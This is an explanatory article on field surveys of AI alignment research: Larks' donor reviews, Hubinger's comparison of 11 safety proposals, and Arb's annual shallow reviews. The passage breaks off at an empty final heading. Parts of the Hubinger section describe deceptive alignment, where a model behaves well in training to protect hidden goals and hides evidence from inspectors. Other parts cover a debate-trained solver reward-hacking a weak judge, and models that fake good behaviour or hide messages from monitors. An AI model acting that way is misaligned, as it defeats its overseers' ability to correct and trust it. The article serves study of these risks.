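# Field overviews and agenda surveys on the AI Alignment Forum

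## What the surveys are, and the annual reviews written for donors

The AI Alignment Forum is a public website where researchers post technical work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The team behind LessWrong, an older and broader discussion site, built the Forum and opened it on 29 October 2018 (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). The two sites share a database, and every Forum post also appears on LessWrong. According to the Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), only 50 to 100 members can post directly or promote a LessWrong post to the Forum, and everyone else's submissions go through review.

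Most posts concern a single idea or result, but a few survey the field, describing who is working on what, and why. These surveys usually divide the field into research agendas. An agenda is a line of work united by shared methods, aims or people, often across several papers and organisations. In 2021, for example, researchers at OpenAI had models summarise books by summarising their own summaries, while Ought, a San Francisco research organisation, was building software that answers research questions in small steps. Both groups wanted people to be able to oversee work too large to check all at once, so a survey might well put both projects under one agenda.

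In an older science, textbooks do this sorting. The Forum's FAQ calls alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have not settled which problems matter or what would count as solving them. Someone who reads ten good papers may still not know how they relate. Researchers also wanted help with this. A poll asked 34 early Forum users how often they wished to see different kinds of content, on a five-point scale. Informal discussion of agendas and the reasons for pursuing them scored 4.1, just behind new machine-learning research at 4.2.

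People have written three kinds of survey of AI alignment research. From 2016 to 2021, a writer called Larks reviewed each year's research for people deciding where to donate. In 2020, Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI on four criteria. From 2023 to 2025, annual "shallow reviews" listed active research agendas with a brief entry for each.

### Larks' method

In his series "AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison", Larks reviewed research in order to compare the charities producing it. He had worked in institutional investment, and he compared his role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities for donors, and more loosely to that of a securities analyst. An analyst uses what a company produces and what it costs to run to judge whether its shares are worth buying. In much the same way, Larks read a research group's publications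 to consider whether it was worth donating to.

He first collected each organisation's output for the year. The 2021 edition covers 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021, and he applied those dates strictly. Anthropic, founded that year, released its first publication one day too late, so its entry contains no research. He then wrote a paragraph on each paper he thought relevant and gave the paper one of 21 informal tags, such as "Interpretability" or "Policy". He worked mainly from public material, emailed the organisations a few simple questions, and sent most of them a draft of their own entry. He generally did not check proofs, and he trusted researchers to have reported their simulations honestly.

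Larks gave papers far more weight than outreach because papers are easier to measure and because he expected progress to come from persuading AI researchers, which he thought good technical work did better than popular or political campaigning. He also favored groups with a track record over promising ones. He thought new groups should raise money from people who know them well, as start-ups do, and ask strangers for it only once they have results that strangers can verify.

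Next he set the output against the group's budget to get a sense of its average cost-effectiveness. An average describes what past money bought. A donor needs to know what the next dollar will buy, which may be very different if the group already has more money than it can use. So Larks made a second comparison, between reserves and budget:

runway in years = (cash + pledged grants) ÷ next year's planned budget

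He treated the result as a rough measure of urgency. A charity with a short runway may have to cut back soon, while one with a long runway holds money that could fund research elsewhere and has less need to convince donors that its work is good. In 2021 he was sceptical of charities that asked for more money to build reserves of much over 18 months. In 2018 the threshold was a year, and he subtracted committed funding from the budget before calculating the runway, so runways from different editions are not strictly comparable.

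### One entry, step by step

Ought's entry in the 2021 edition contains one paper, on a benchmark called RAFT, which tests how well language models sort real-world texts into categories after seeing only a few examples. The benchmark is meant to measure how far models are from automating economically valuable work. Larks described the paper in three sentences and tagged it "Capabilities". He did not evaluate it, though elsewhere in the edition he wrote that safety research is worth less to the extent that it also makes AI more capable.

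The entry then reports that Ought spent $1.2 million in 2020 and $1.4 million in 2021, and planned to spend about $2 million in 2022. The cost-effectiveness comparison can't be meant literally, as one paper for $1.4 million, because Ought was by then building Elicit, an automated research assistant, and a list of papers hardly reflects work on software. With $3.8 million in cash and pledges, Ought had 3.8 ÷ 2.0 = 1.9 years of runway, somewhat more than the 18 months at which Larks began to lose sympathy. The entry ends with a link for donors and no recommendation.

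The same arithmetic gave very different answers across the field. Larks' quotients differ slightly in places from what the rounded figures below would give.

| Organisation | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Cash and pledges | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (forecasting research) | $240,000 | $650,000 | $340,000 | 0.5 years |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (support for university groups) | $2.3m | $2.0m | $2.4m | 1.2 years |
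| Ought | $1.4m | $2.0m | $3.8m | 1.9 years |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI (mathematical research) | about $7.5m | $6m | $30m | 5.2 years |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (academic group at Berkeley) | $1.25m | $1.75m | $11m | 6.2 years |

Larks lacked some of the information needed to compare certain groups. MIRI kept most of its research private by policy, and Larks said this made the organization very difficult to evaluate. Oxford University had temporarily barred its Future of Humanity Institute from fundraising, so the institute shared no financial figures. Another Oxford group told him that its runway meant little because the university required it to fund each employee several years ahead.

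### What the 2021 edition concluded

Larks posted the edition on 23 December 2021. The Effective Altruism Forum, where he also published it, lists it as a 73-minute read, up from 68 minutes the year before. Larks advised against reading it from start to finish.

The review ends with a few paragraphs of conclusions. The field was growing in both money and people, and Larks thought both made things harder for individual donors. More and more of the best work was happening inside companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, where a donation could do little, and many non-profits were already well funded. He did not rank the organisations.

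He did say where he was donating his own money, but he wrote it in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, so that readers could reach their own view before seeing his. He chose the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers and small projects, and his probable second choice was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. He added that nobody should take this as a recommendation, because he had many conflicts of interest.

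Larks's decision to give to a fund that produces no research is odd, given that he had spent most of the edition judging what research organisations produced. The groups he thought did the best research were mostly companies, or already had the money they needed, or disclosed too little for him to evaluate. His case for the fund rested on other evidence. He had gone through its roughly $4.96 million of grants for 2021 and estimated that 85% of the money went to grants he would have made himself. He had also asked each organisation which other group it would most like to see funded, and the fund won easily. This evidence outweighed his lengthy complaint about the fund's transparency: the payout total on its website was about eight months and $3.5 million out of date.

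### How well the method holds up

Larks said in his conclusion that he had tried to "subjectively weigh" each group's productivity against its resources. He gave figures for the budgets, but the value he assigned to the research was his own opinion, so two donors could accept every figure in the edition and still disagree completely about where to give. He rarely stated that opinion in a way that let readers compare organisations. He called a handful of papers "excellent" and only described many others.

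In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Alex Flint praised Larks for reading the papers and forming a view instead of relying on a metric such as a paper count. But he pointed out that Larks's conclusions then depend on what makes research valuable. Flint's own answer was "depth", meaning work that advances the understanding of how to build beneficial AI, and he had no idea how to spot it quickly. Even with hindsight, he found it very hard to say which papers from 2012 or 2018 had turned out to matter. If he is right, a review published weeks after the year's last paper is a much more reliable guide to what a group did than to how valuable the work was.

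Flint objected more strongly to the model of progress behind the reviews. Larks described a research flywheel in which researchers identify interesting problems, which attracts new people; they solve some of those problems, which attracts more people through credibility and prestige; and the cycle repeats. Flint called this "completely wrong". He argued that a bigger field produces more noise, which most people find hard to ignore, just as programmers struggle to do careful work in a sprawling codebase. One commenter doubted the analogy, reported that a MIRI researcher had said he hardly read other people's work anyway, and thought the pressure to publish constantly did more damage. Flint replied with a narrower claim. He was happy to help anyone who wanted to work on safety, but he worried about using prestige to attract people who didn't particularly care about it. This claim is easier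 to defend, and it still applies to the flywheel's second step. Larks repeated the flywheel unchanged in the 2021 edition.

In the comments on the 2021 edition, a reader asked why Larks had for the second year left out infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and decide under uncertainty. Larks replied, in *All of Larks's Comments + Replies*, that he gave priority to posts from named organisations, and that their author had listed no affiliation on the infra-Bayesianism posts. No institution had mentioned the work to him or, as far as he had noticed, listed it on its research page, and none of the posts ranked that high by reader votes. On reflection he conceded that the work did seem to belong to MIRI, whose own summary of 2020 had included it among the institute's most interesting public work. His filters are sensible for one person with a job and a few weeks to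 spare, but they favour research with an institution's name on it.

Ought's entry didn't explain how Elicit would help with alignment. Larks had written that Ought studied ways of breaking hard-to-check tasks into easily checked ones, so that people could oversee AI. He then described Elicit, the group's current project, as a research assistant that could propose research directions and help with literature reviews. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum could not see the connection, and one of Ought's co-founders explained Elicit's theory of change, or how the work is supposed to make AI safer, in the comments. Developers can train an AI system end to end, so that it learns a whole task at once, or they can break the task into subtasks that a person can understand. To answer a scientific question from the literature, Elicit might list subquestions, find the most relevant papers for each,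 draw an answer from each abstract, and combine the answers. The co-founder thought breaking tasks down could be a safer way to train powerful AI if it scaled as well as end-to-end training, and Elicit was a test of whether it would. The co-founder also hoped such tools would make AI more useful for policy research and for working out what is true, and not only for persuasion and other goals with quick feedback.

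The co-founder saw Elicit as the natural continuation of Ought's earlier studies, which had tested the same idea with human participants. Larks' entry mentions both projects but doesn't explain how one led to the other. However, the co-founder has an interest in how donors see Ought, and the comment gave no results on whether the step-by-step approach was keeping up.

Since 2018 Larks had stated a mild preference for funding projects outside the San Francisco Bay Area, which he considered expensive, dysfunctional and over-favoured by funders. Owain Evans, two of whose papers Larks had reviewed in the same edition, suggested testing this view against results by matching organisations by research area and comparing the Bay Area with London, Oxford and Cambridge. For example, one could compare OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind, or the long-term research at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy with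 the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge. Researchers had not been assigned to these places at random, but Evans thought enough people had worked on both sides for the comparison to be informative.

Larks was sceptical because the sample was small and the data messy. More importantly, he said, location only helps with things a reviewer cannot observe directly, and once he had read a group's research, knowing its location added almost nothing. He believed, without having checked, that he had supported more Bay Area organisations than others in the past. Evans mostly agreed, then asked whether five years of observation had changed Larks' preference about location, and how much he expected quality to differ between new organisations in the two places, though he said Larks need not answer. It was a good question because, by Larks' own argument, the preference should hardly affect the organisations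 he reviewed. It would mainly affect new groups with little published research, where he thought outside donors should be most cautious.

Larks told readers of the 2021 edition to assume that he might have a conflict of interest with any organisation in it. When a commenter proposed labelling each conflict as mild or strong, he replied that he had drafted something similar, but that another ethical constraint made it difficult to reveal even which groups were involved. This is a serious gap in a review that depends on one person's judgement, because readers cannot correct for bias if they don't know which organisations it affects.

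### The end of the series

In *Larks's Quick takes*, Larks announced on 30 August 2022 that he would stop writing the annual reviews after six years. He said that they took a great deal of time, that he was busy, and that his conflicts of interest had multiplied. He had also written them partly to stay involved in the community, and staying involved no longer required that effort.

Larks's remaining reason was that large donors now funded the field much better than when he began. In his last edition, he estimated that Open Philanthropy alone had spent about $68.5 million on AI in the previous 12 months. He argued that if large donors already supported a big organisation, a small gift would mostly displace money they would have given anyway. If they had looked at a big organisation and turned it down, a small donor who disagreed was probably wrong. If an organisation was too small for them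 to have heard of, Larks probably couldn't help either.

Two of those who replied drew the opposite conclusion. Nuño Sempere suggested hiring a research assistant, which Larks had considered in the 2021 edition, and argued that the reviews could now do good by changing the minds of large funders. Ozzie Gooen thought the reviews might be more valuable than ever, with more activity and more decisions to inform, though he granted that Larks' time had also become more valuable. On LessWrong, a reader replied in *Larks's Shortform* that they had never cared about the donation question and had used the reviews to catch up on research.

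Larks was never sure how many people he had helped. Some donors told him, sometimes years later, that the reviews had been useful, but they generally didn't say how much difference the reviews had made. He later wrote that the highlight was probably a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, though he knew of nothing specific that Suleyman had done as a result.

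## Evan Hubinger's comparison of 11 proposals on four criteria

While Larks compared organisations, Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, compared plans for using the machine-learning methods of the time to build advanced AI safely. He posted the comparison on the Forum in May 2020 and released a paper version that December.

Hubinger (2020) thought existing overviews covered some individual plans well but rarely compared plans directly. He also thought most focused on choosing the right training objective and neglected whether the trained model would pursue it. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, he therefore described 11 plans, each with safeguards against both choosing the wrong objective and training a model that doesn't pursue the intended one, and assessed them all on the same four criteria. He warned that these were his own versions of the plans,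 which the original proponents might not endorse. He left out plans that abandon machine learning, plans that rely on some other powerful technology, and global agreements not to build advanced AI.

### The four criteria

Developers train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score better. The objective is whatever the score measures, and it is *outer aligned* if we would like a model that was trying to optimise it. Keeping people talking, for example, is a bad objective for a chatbot, and better training on it will make the chatbot worse for its users.

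*Inner alignment* concerns whether the training process can guarantee a model that is trying to achieve the objective. Training rewards good behaviour, but a model may behave well for the wrong reason. In deceptive alignment, a case Hubinger returned to throughout, a model has other goals and behaves well during training so that its developers don't change those goals.

A proposal is *training competitive* if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could carry out the training without losing its entire lead. It is *performance competitive* if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

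A lab that is six months ahead of its rivals might have two safe methods to choose from. The first would add a year to training but produce a general assistant as good as anything the rivals will build, so it is performance competitive but not training competitive. The second would add only two weeks, well within the lab's lead, but produce a system that can only solve mathematics problems. It is training competitive but not performance competitive, because customers who want help running a business will buy a rival's less safe product.

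A commenter on *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* doubted that the two kinds of competitiveness really differ. The commenter argued that if more training always improves a model, poor performance just means too little training, and only performance per dollar matters. Another reader replied that most training runs eventually level off, as the game-playing system AlphaZero's did. The commenter accepted this for a single model but not for a family of models, since GPT-3 cost more to train than GPT-2 and worked better. The mathematics system above supports keeping the two criteria separate, because no amount of extra training on mathematics would teach it to run a business.

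Hubinger included competitiveness because doing nothing would be perfectly safe but wouldn't help. He didn't score or rank the proposals, and most of his verdicts are conditional.

### The proposals

Many of the 11 proposals share components. In amplification, a person uses an AI model's help to answer or judge more than they could alone. Transparency tools let people inspect what a model is computing internally. In relaxed adversarial training, an overseer estimates how likely a model is to do something catastrophic, and training pushes that estimate down. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial, error and reward.

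| Proposal | What developers would do |
|---|---|
| 1. RL + transparency tools | Train agents together where honesty and cooperation pay off, then inspect them for deception |
| 2. Imitative amplification + intermittent oversight | Train a model to imitate a person who has the model's help, and inspect it at intervals |
| 3. Imitative amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Do the same, but train against the overseer's estimate of catastrophe instead of only inspecting |
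| 4. Approval-based amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Train a model to win the approval of a person who has the model's help |
| 5. Microscope AI | Train a model only to predict, then study its internals to learn what it has learned |
| 6. STEM AI | Train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never models people |
| 7. Narrow reward modelling + transparency tools | Learn from human feedback what counts as success in one area, and train an agent that halts outside it |
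| 8. Recursive reward modelling + relaxed adversarial training | Extend this to general tasks, with earlier models helping people give feedback |
| 9. Debate with transparency tools | Train two copies of a model to argue before a human judge and inspect each other's internals |
| 10. Amplification with an auxiliary RL objective + relaxed adversarial training | Add to imitation a reward for helping the person do well in some environment |
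| 11. Amplification alongside RL + relaxed adversarial training | Train an agent by RL and a second model that explains the agent to a person, then discard the agent |

### Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight

This plan starts with a model, M, that answers questions, and a person who can consult it. To decide whether a city should build a tram line, the person might ask M about the cost, the likely number of passengers and the experience of other cities, and then combine the replies. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the person and the model working together. Developers train the model to imitate Amp(M), so that it gives unaided the answer the person gave with help. The person then consults this better model, and the process repeats:

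M₁ imitates Amp(M₀), M₂ imitates Amp(M₁), M₃ imitates Amp(M₂), and so on.

Each round adds a layer of consultation. If everyone asks three smaller questions, M₁ stands in for one person, M₂ for a person with three assistants, and M₃ for a person whose three assistants each have three of their own, which makes 13 people. By the tenth round, the model stands in for 29,524 people. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the process would produce an endless tree of people consulting people. Paul Christiano, who proposed this family of methods, calls the tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

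Whenever the target of imitation changes, a person with access to a previous version of the model inspects the current one, using transparency tools and inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Training moves the model towards HCH, so the objective is outer aligned only if HCH is aligned. Hubinger was fairly hopeful that it is, since the tree consists only of people and developers can control what those people do. But he acknowledged that the people in the tree might carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

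He was less sure about inner alignment. The overseer has to catch deception as soon as it begins, because a deceptive model may start hiding the evidence. The overseer is always at least as strong as the system the model learned to imitate, but the model may grow stronger than that system. Hubinger therefore suggested checking for deception indirectly, by testing for what he called myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, rather than by the answer's consequences, so it should never conclude that deception is a good strategy. When a reader asked how to test for myopia, he replied that nobody really knew yet, though he guessed it would be easier than testing for deception directly.

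Another reader suggested that oversight might fail if a new model detected that its goals differed from its overseer's and hid this. The previous model, while helping the overseer examine its successor, might then reach the same conclusion and hide it too. Hubinger agreed that this could be quite difficult to prevent. He again proposed checking for myopia, so much of the plan's safety depended on a test that nobody had built.

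On training competitiveness, Hubinger expected imitation of human language to work for mainly intellectual tasks, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Training could also stall if the models were too opaque to pass inspection.

Performance competitiveness also depends on HCH. If people can always split a problem they can't solve into easier ones, the tree should be able to do what we want from advanced AI, unless some problems take a flash of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce. HCH therefore has to be both safe and extremely capable, and nobody can run an endless tree of people to check whether it is.

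### Microscope AI

Microscope AI, an idea Hubinger took from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, is a plan to extract what a predictive model has learned and leave the decisions to people. Developers train a model purely to predict some body of data, using transparency tools to check that it isn't pursuing any goal. A model that predicts well must have learned something about its subject, so they then use the same tools to find out what. For example, if a model could predict from eye scans which patients would develop heart disease, researchers would look inside it for the signs it relied on and teach them to doctors, rather than let the model treat patients.

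Although the plan was cautious, Hubinger thought it probably failed on outer alignment. He drew on Christiano's argument about an ideal predictor, which considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the simpler ones. Some of those programs might contain agents that predict accurately until a prediction matters and then distort it, so perfect prediction might be dangerous. But no computer can run this ideal predictor, and Hubinger thought that approximations a computer can run could be completely fine.

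A reader asked why this wasn't an inner alignment failure, since the developers wanted a model that predicts and got one that schemes. Hubinger answered that he was judging outer alignment "at optimum", by what a model with the best possible score would do. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, didn't usually think of outer alignment this way. He pointed out that in almost any real scoring system, a model gets the best possible score by tampering with the scoring. A plan can therefore fail on Hubinger's definition because of behaviour that no real model would come close to showing, and his verdict on microscope AI is probably an example.

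For inner alignment, the plan is to have no goal-directed model and to halt training if one appears. This avoids many of the worst problems, but Hubinger doubted that prediction can be so cleanly separated from goal-seeking. To predict a chess champion's next move, for instance, a model may have to search for good moves itself. Even if the two are clearly distinct in theory, the tools would have to detect that a model had become goal-seeking before it learned to hide this.

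Training looked competitive because companies were already building powerful predictors such as GPT-2, but nobody knew how much it would cost to extract what these models had learned. Hubinger called performance "perhaps the biggest question mark". Microscope AI cannot control a robot, and it doesn't help with small decisions that are too numerous to pay people to make. He thought it could compete where a few decisions matter a lot, as in running a company or directing research, and especially where customers will pay extra to have a person decide.

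Hubinger did not grade the 11 proposals, but one commenter did, using two scales of their own: how well a system would do in a contest for world power, and how much they would trust it in unfamiliar situations. Microscope AI got "very low" for power and "high" for trust, while plain reinforcement learning with transparency tools got "high" for power and "very low" for trust.

Microscope AI has had some partial successors. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists work on discovering concepts inside AlphaZero and teaching them to people. This is the second half of the Microscope AI plan, though AlphaZero would fail the first half because it is trained to win. The survey also lists "Scientist AI", Yoshua Bengio's project to build models that understand the world without acting in it. Bengio's team hopes to use such models to speed up science and to check the actions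 that riskier AI agents propose.

### Why these 11?

Shah noted in his newsletter summary that most of the proposals follow a formula. Seven combine a recursive technique for outer alignment, in which models help supervise later models, with a technique for robustness. The first is debate, recursive reward modelling or some form of amplification, and the second is transparency tools, relaxed adversarial training or intermittent oversight. Two more (numbers 1 and 7) have the same structure without the recursion, and only microscope AI and STEM AI do not fit the formula.

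Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, started from this grouping and asked why Hubinger had picked these 11 proposals when recombining their parts would produce many more. If we count imitative and approval-based amplification separately, there are four recursive techniques and three robustness techniques, which makes 12 simple pairings. Hubinger covered five of them, plus two more elaborate versions of one.

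Ngo also showed that the recursive techniques are closely related. In each, developers train a new model using Amp(M), a person helped by the current model, M. The new model can learn to imitate Amp(M), to win its approval, to maximise a reward it specifies, or to beat it in a debate. A commenter objected to the description of debate, because in debate a model argues against itself and Amp(M) is closer to the judge. Ngo accepted that as a reasonable description and said he had wanted to emphasise the similarity.

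In place of a list, he offered six dimensions on which any proposal could score high or low:

- how much it relies on good human supervision
- how much it depends on a particular structure, such as a tree of subtasks
- how far it sets AI systems against one another
- how much it uses natural language
- how much it requires people to understand a model's internals
- how much it depends on the choice of training environment or data

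Imitative amplification demands the most from the supervisor, who has to identify a good action at every step. Microscope AI needs hardly any supervision but requires a detailed understanding of the model. Ngo hoped that the dimensions would also suggest new proposals, such as a STEM AI whose models challenge one another's results as scientists do. He admitted that some of the ratings were very subjective. The dimensions don't show whether any proposal would work, so they can only complement Hubinger's criteria.

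Ngo suggested evaluating proposals by asking separately how much each would help if certain assumptions about future AI were true, and how likely those assumptions are. This would suit Hubinger's material well, because so many of his verdicts take the form "safe if HCH is safe".

Hubinger recommended the post to another reader who had been trying to sort alignment research into high-level categories. The reader replied that it hadn't helped, even on a second reading, because it focused more on working out each proposal than on grouping them.

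Hubinger explained his selection by saying that a fuller list would mostly contain more combinations of the same parts, which he didn't think would add much. In saying so, he more or less grants Ngo's point. His explanation is also a fair defence of a post meant to show how to evaluate a plan, though it makes the number 11 fairly arbitrary.

Hubinger revised the criteria in 2021, when he proposed that researchers write a "training story" for each plan. The story consists of a training goal, which describes the kind of model the developers want and how it should work inside, and a training rationale, which explains why the training process should produce that model. He then asked whether each part was aligned and whether it was competitive. This still gives four questions, but they are no longer divided into outer and inner alignment. That division suits plans for a model that optimises its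 objective, but it fits microscope AI badly. *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* reproduces one of his example stories, in which transparency tools are mainly used to confirm that a nudge during training was enough to prevent goal-directed optimisation.

### What became of amplification and debate

By 2023 both names had become less common. The *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* listed them in an appendix called "Graveyard". According to its notes, iterated amplification had turned into "critiques" and recursive reward modelling, and debate was "now called Critiques", though the main text described one active collaboration as "debate 2.0".

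A commenter disputed the account of amplification, writing that iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are separate proposals for solving a wider problem called scalable oversight. That problem is how to give good training signals to AI systems whose work people can't easily check. The commenter was right that the methods differ, but Hubinger had described recursive reward modelling as effectively a form of amplification that uses reward learning instead of imitation, so the reviewers had reason to treat it as amplification's successor. Google DeepMind has since kept part of the name for its "amplified oversight" team.

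There is now some evidence against amplification's central assumption that people can break hard tasks into easier ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but not whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. This is one experiment, but Hubinger's plan requires the assisted overseer to detect deception.

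Debate has done better. The 2025 review by Arb Research again lists it as an agenda in its own right, with six outputs for the year. It rests on the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, so a judge can learn from two debaters without trusting either. The theory looks strong. Hubinger cited a proof that debaters of unlimited ability could convince a judge of the answer to any problem in a vast class called NEXP, though he cautioned that no real model has unlimited ability. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) addresses a related difficulty, which is that we may not know how to train a model to find an answer even if a debate could certify it.

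Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have since trained models through debate, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One copy of a model solved mathematics problems and another criticised the solutions, while a weaker model judged. Without the critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its score rose as its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of that gap, and accuracy held up as training went on. But in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the team had to limit its critiques to 150 words. For Hubinger, the outer alignment of debate depended on whether honest argument would win by default, and in these trials it did not.

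Debate also seems to help human judges, at least modestly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

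Neither experiment tested all of Hubinger's ninth proposal. In his version, the debaters also inspect each other's internals and win by exposing deception, which was how he proposed to address inner alignment. Kenton and colleagues hid each debater's private reasoning from the other, and Carro and colleagues did no training.

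## The annual shallow reviews of live research agendas

The shallow reviews cover as many active agendas as possible in a few lines each, whereas Hubinger examined 11 plans closely. Gavin Leech, of the research organisation Arb, posted the first review in November 2023. He had entered the field five years earlier and thought its agendas had changed completely since then, but he could find no current record of which ideas people had abandoned and which they had renamed.

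*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* was Leech's attempt at an index. Someone who had heard an exciting idea at a conference could look up what had become of it and roughly how many people were working on it. Larks had written for donors, but Leech mainly wanted to help people find things, and he expected them to search the post rather than read it. He ended with "See you in 5 years", but new editions followed in 2024 and 2025.

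Leech wrote the first edition without funding. He disclosed that he often worked with two research groups it mentioned, that the grantmaker Lightspeed had given Arb an open-ended grant, and that the Center for Human-Compatible AI had once bought him a burrito. Larks had not felt able to name his conflicts. Five people, some using pseudonyms, wrote *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). Donors on the funding site Manifund paid for it, with a top-up from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, also funded the third edition, which Arb Research published on 17 December 2025. The same funder supports many of the agendas listed there, though this matters less because the reviews don't rank agendas.

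The authors call the reviews shallow because they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spend little time on each entry, about an hour in 2024 and two hours in 2025. They used only public information in those two editions, whereas Leech drew on some private correspondence in 2023.

One commenter on the first edition wanted a much deeper, "extremely opinionated" survey that would describe every agenda from a single viewpoint and identify the assumptions each one depends on. Another replied that they had written an opinionated assessment of someone else's agenda about three times, and that each had taken around 100 hours. In two hours, a reviewer can find out who works on an agenda and what they have published, but can rarely judge whether the work is succeeding.

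### How the authors find the work

In 2023, Leech included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. He wrote that the list was probably a couple of months out of date because he didn't go to parties.

The 2024 edition started from his list and set aside agendas that had published nothing that year. It looked for new ones by scraping every Alignment Forum post, reviewing the top 100 by reader votes and novelty, and searching machine-learning conferences and arXiv, the main online archive for papers in the field. Its test for including something was still "vibes", meaning whether it seemed relevant to the reviewers.

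Arb Research made the process much more systematic in 2025:

1. The team collected over 3,000 links. These came from every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post, LessWrong's posts on AI, other people's reading lists, and a year of Twitter.
2. A language model extracted details from the links, filtered out irrelevant ones and assigned the rest to agendas.
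3. The model's omissions turned out to be systematic, so the team went through the remaining links by hand, reclassified them and added many more.
4. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed the draft, which ran to about 80 pages. The team then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

The team checked by hand only what the language model had accepted. They had set the filter cautiously, but they could still have missed a relevant paper that it wrongly rejected.

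The reviews contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb's explanation was "We looked harder and the field has grown." Looking harder probably accounts for most of the last jump, because Arb estimated that the field was growing by around 20% a year, which would have turned 300 links into only 360. The totals are rough, since Arb also says in the same post that it kept about 700 of the more than 2,000 links it collected.

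### What an entry contains

A typical entry has a short summary, a theory of change, some names, an estimate of staffing, the funders, the year's outputs and any published critiques. The authors count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on an agenda count as one. The names are there to help readers find someone to ask, and Leech told a commenter that being named was not meant as an honour.

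The staffing figures are too imprecise to show trends. The authors put iterative alignment, the routine work of training models to produce better outputs, at roughly 1,000 FTEs in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. All three estimates could be right whether this work grew or shrank. In 2024 the authors also hoped to show funders how much each agenda had already received, but funding was even harder to estimate than staffing, and they stopped collecting the figures in 2025.

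In 2023 most entries also had a line for five criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field. These included whether a group could keep secrets and whether it was committed to the common good. Leech always left a question mark there to remind readers how little researchers often know about one another. The 2024 authors dropped the line because they had made their point.

They replaced it with three labels, two of which they adapted from a grid by Richard Ngo. The *target case* is the difficulty of the situation the research is meant for. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reaches its answers, and it is hard for models to deceive people at the first attempt. In the worst case, models seek power, hide messages in their text and fake good behaviour from the start. The pessimistic case lies between the two.

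Two agendas put protections around a model but have different target cases. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025), an entry on the third edition's website, covers filters and monitors that block harmful behaviour, such as a model breaking its rules after a user tricks it. Its target case is "average", Ngo's name for the optimistic case. Control research targets the worst case because it assumes that the model is trying to defeat the protections.

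The *broad approach* is the kind of work involved. Engineers adjust a model and see whether its outputs improve. Behavioural researchers study how outputs depend on inputs, and cognitive researchers study the algorithms inside the model. The authors added mathematics and philosophy, which supply concepts for the other three.

These labels are guesses, and they sometimes change. Sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate concepts that people can understand, went from "pessimistic" in 2024 to "average" in 2025. The researcher behind another 2024 entry objected that his work was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case", and the authors changed the label.

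The third label records which of 13 problems an agenda could help with if it succeeded. The list comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), 29 agendas address the danger that goals learned in training will carry over badly to new situations, and 26 address the danger that a superintelligent system will fool its human supervisors. None addresses the worry that any plan good enough to prevent disaster may be too complex for people to understand.

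These counts don't show which problems are neglected. The 2024 review says that the problem that had no agendas was largely outside its scope. It also notes that iterative alignment, by far the largest agenda, "implicitly questions this framing", so the label means little for much of the field's workforce.

When an agenda produces no public work for a year, the authors move it to a separate list, and when they know it is inactive, they put it in the "Graveyard". This can be misleading because work on an agenda can continue after its team disbands. The 2024 Graveyard included the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team, and a reader asked whether the team itself was gone too, as press reports suggested. One of the authors replied that related work continued elsewhere in OpenAI and at other organizations, and the reader agreed that the agenda was still active.

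Ideas can also return under another name. The 2023 review had an entry for Anthropic's work on overseeing models by reading their written reasoning. The 2024 review found no public output from it. The 2025 review listed 17 outputs and an estimated 10 to 100 FTEs for "chain of thought monitoring", which is much the same idea.

### One agenda in three editions

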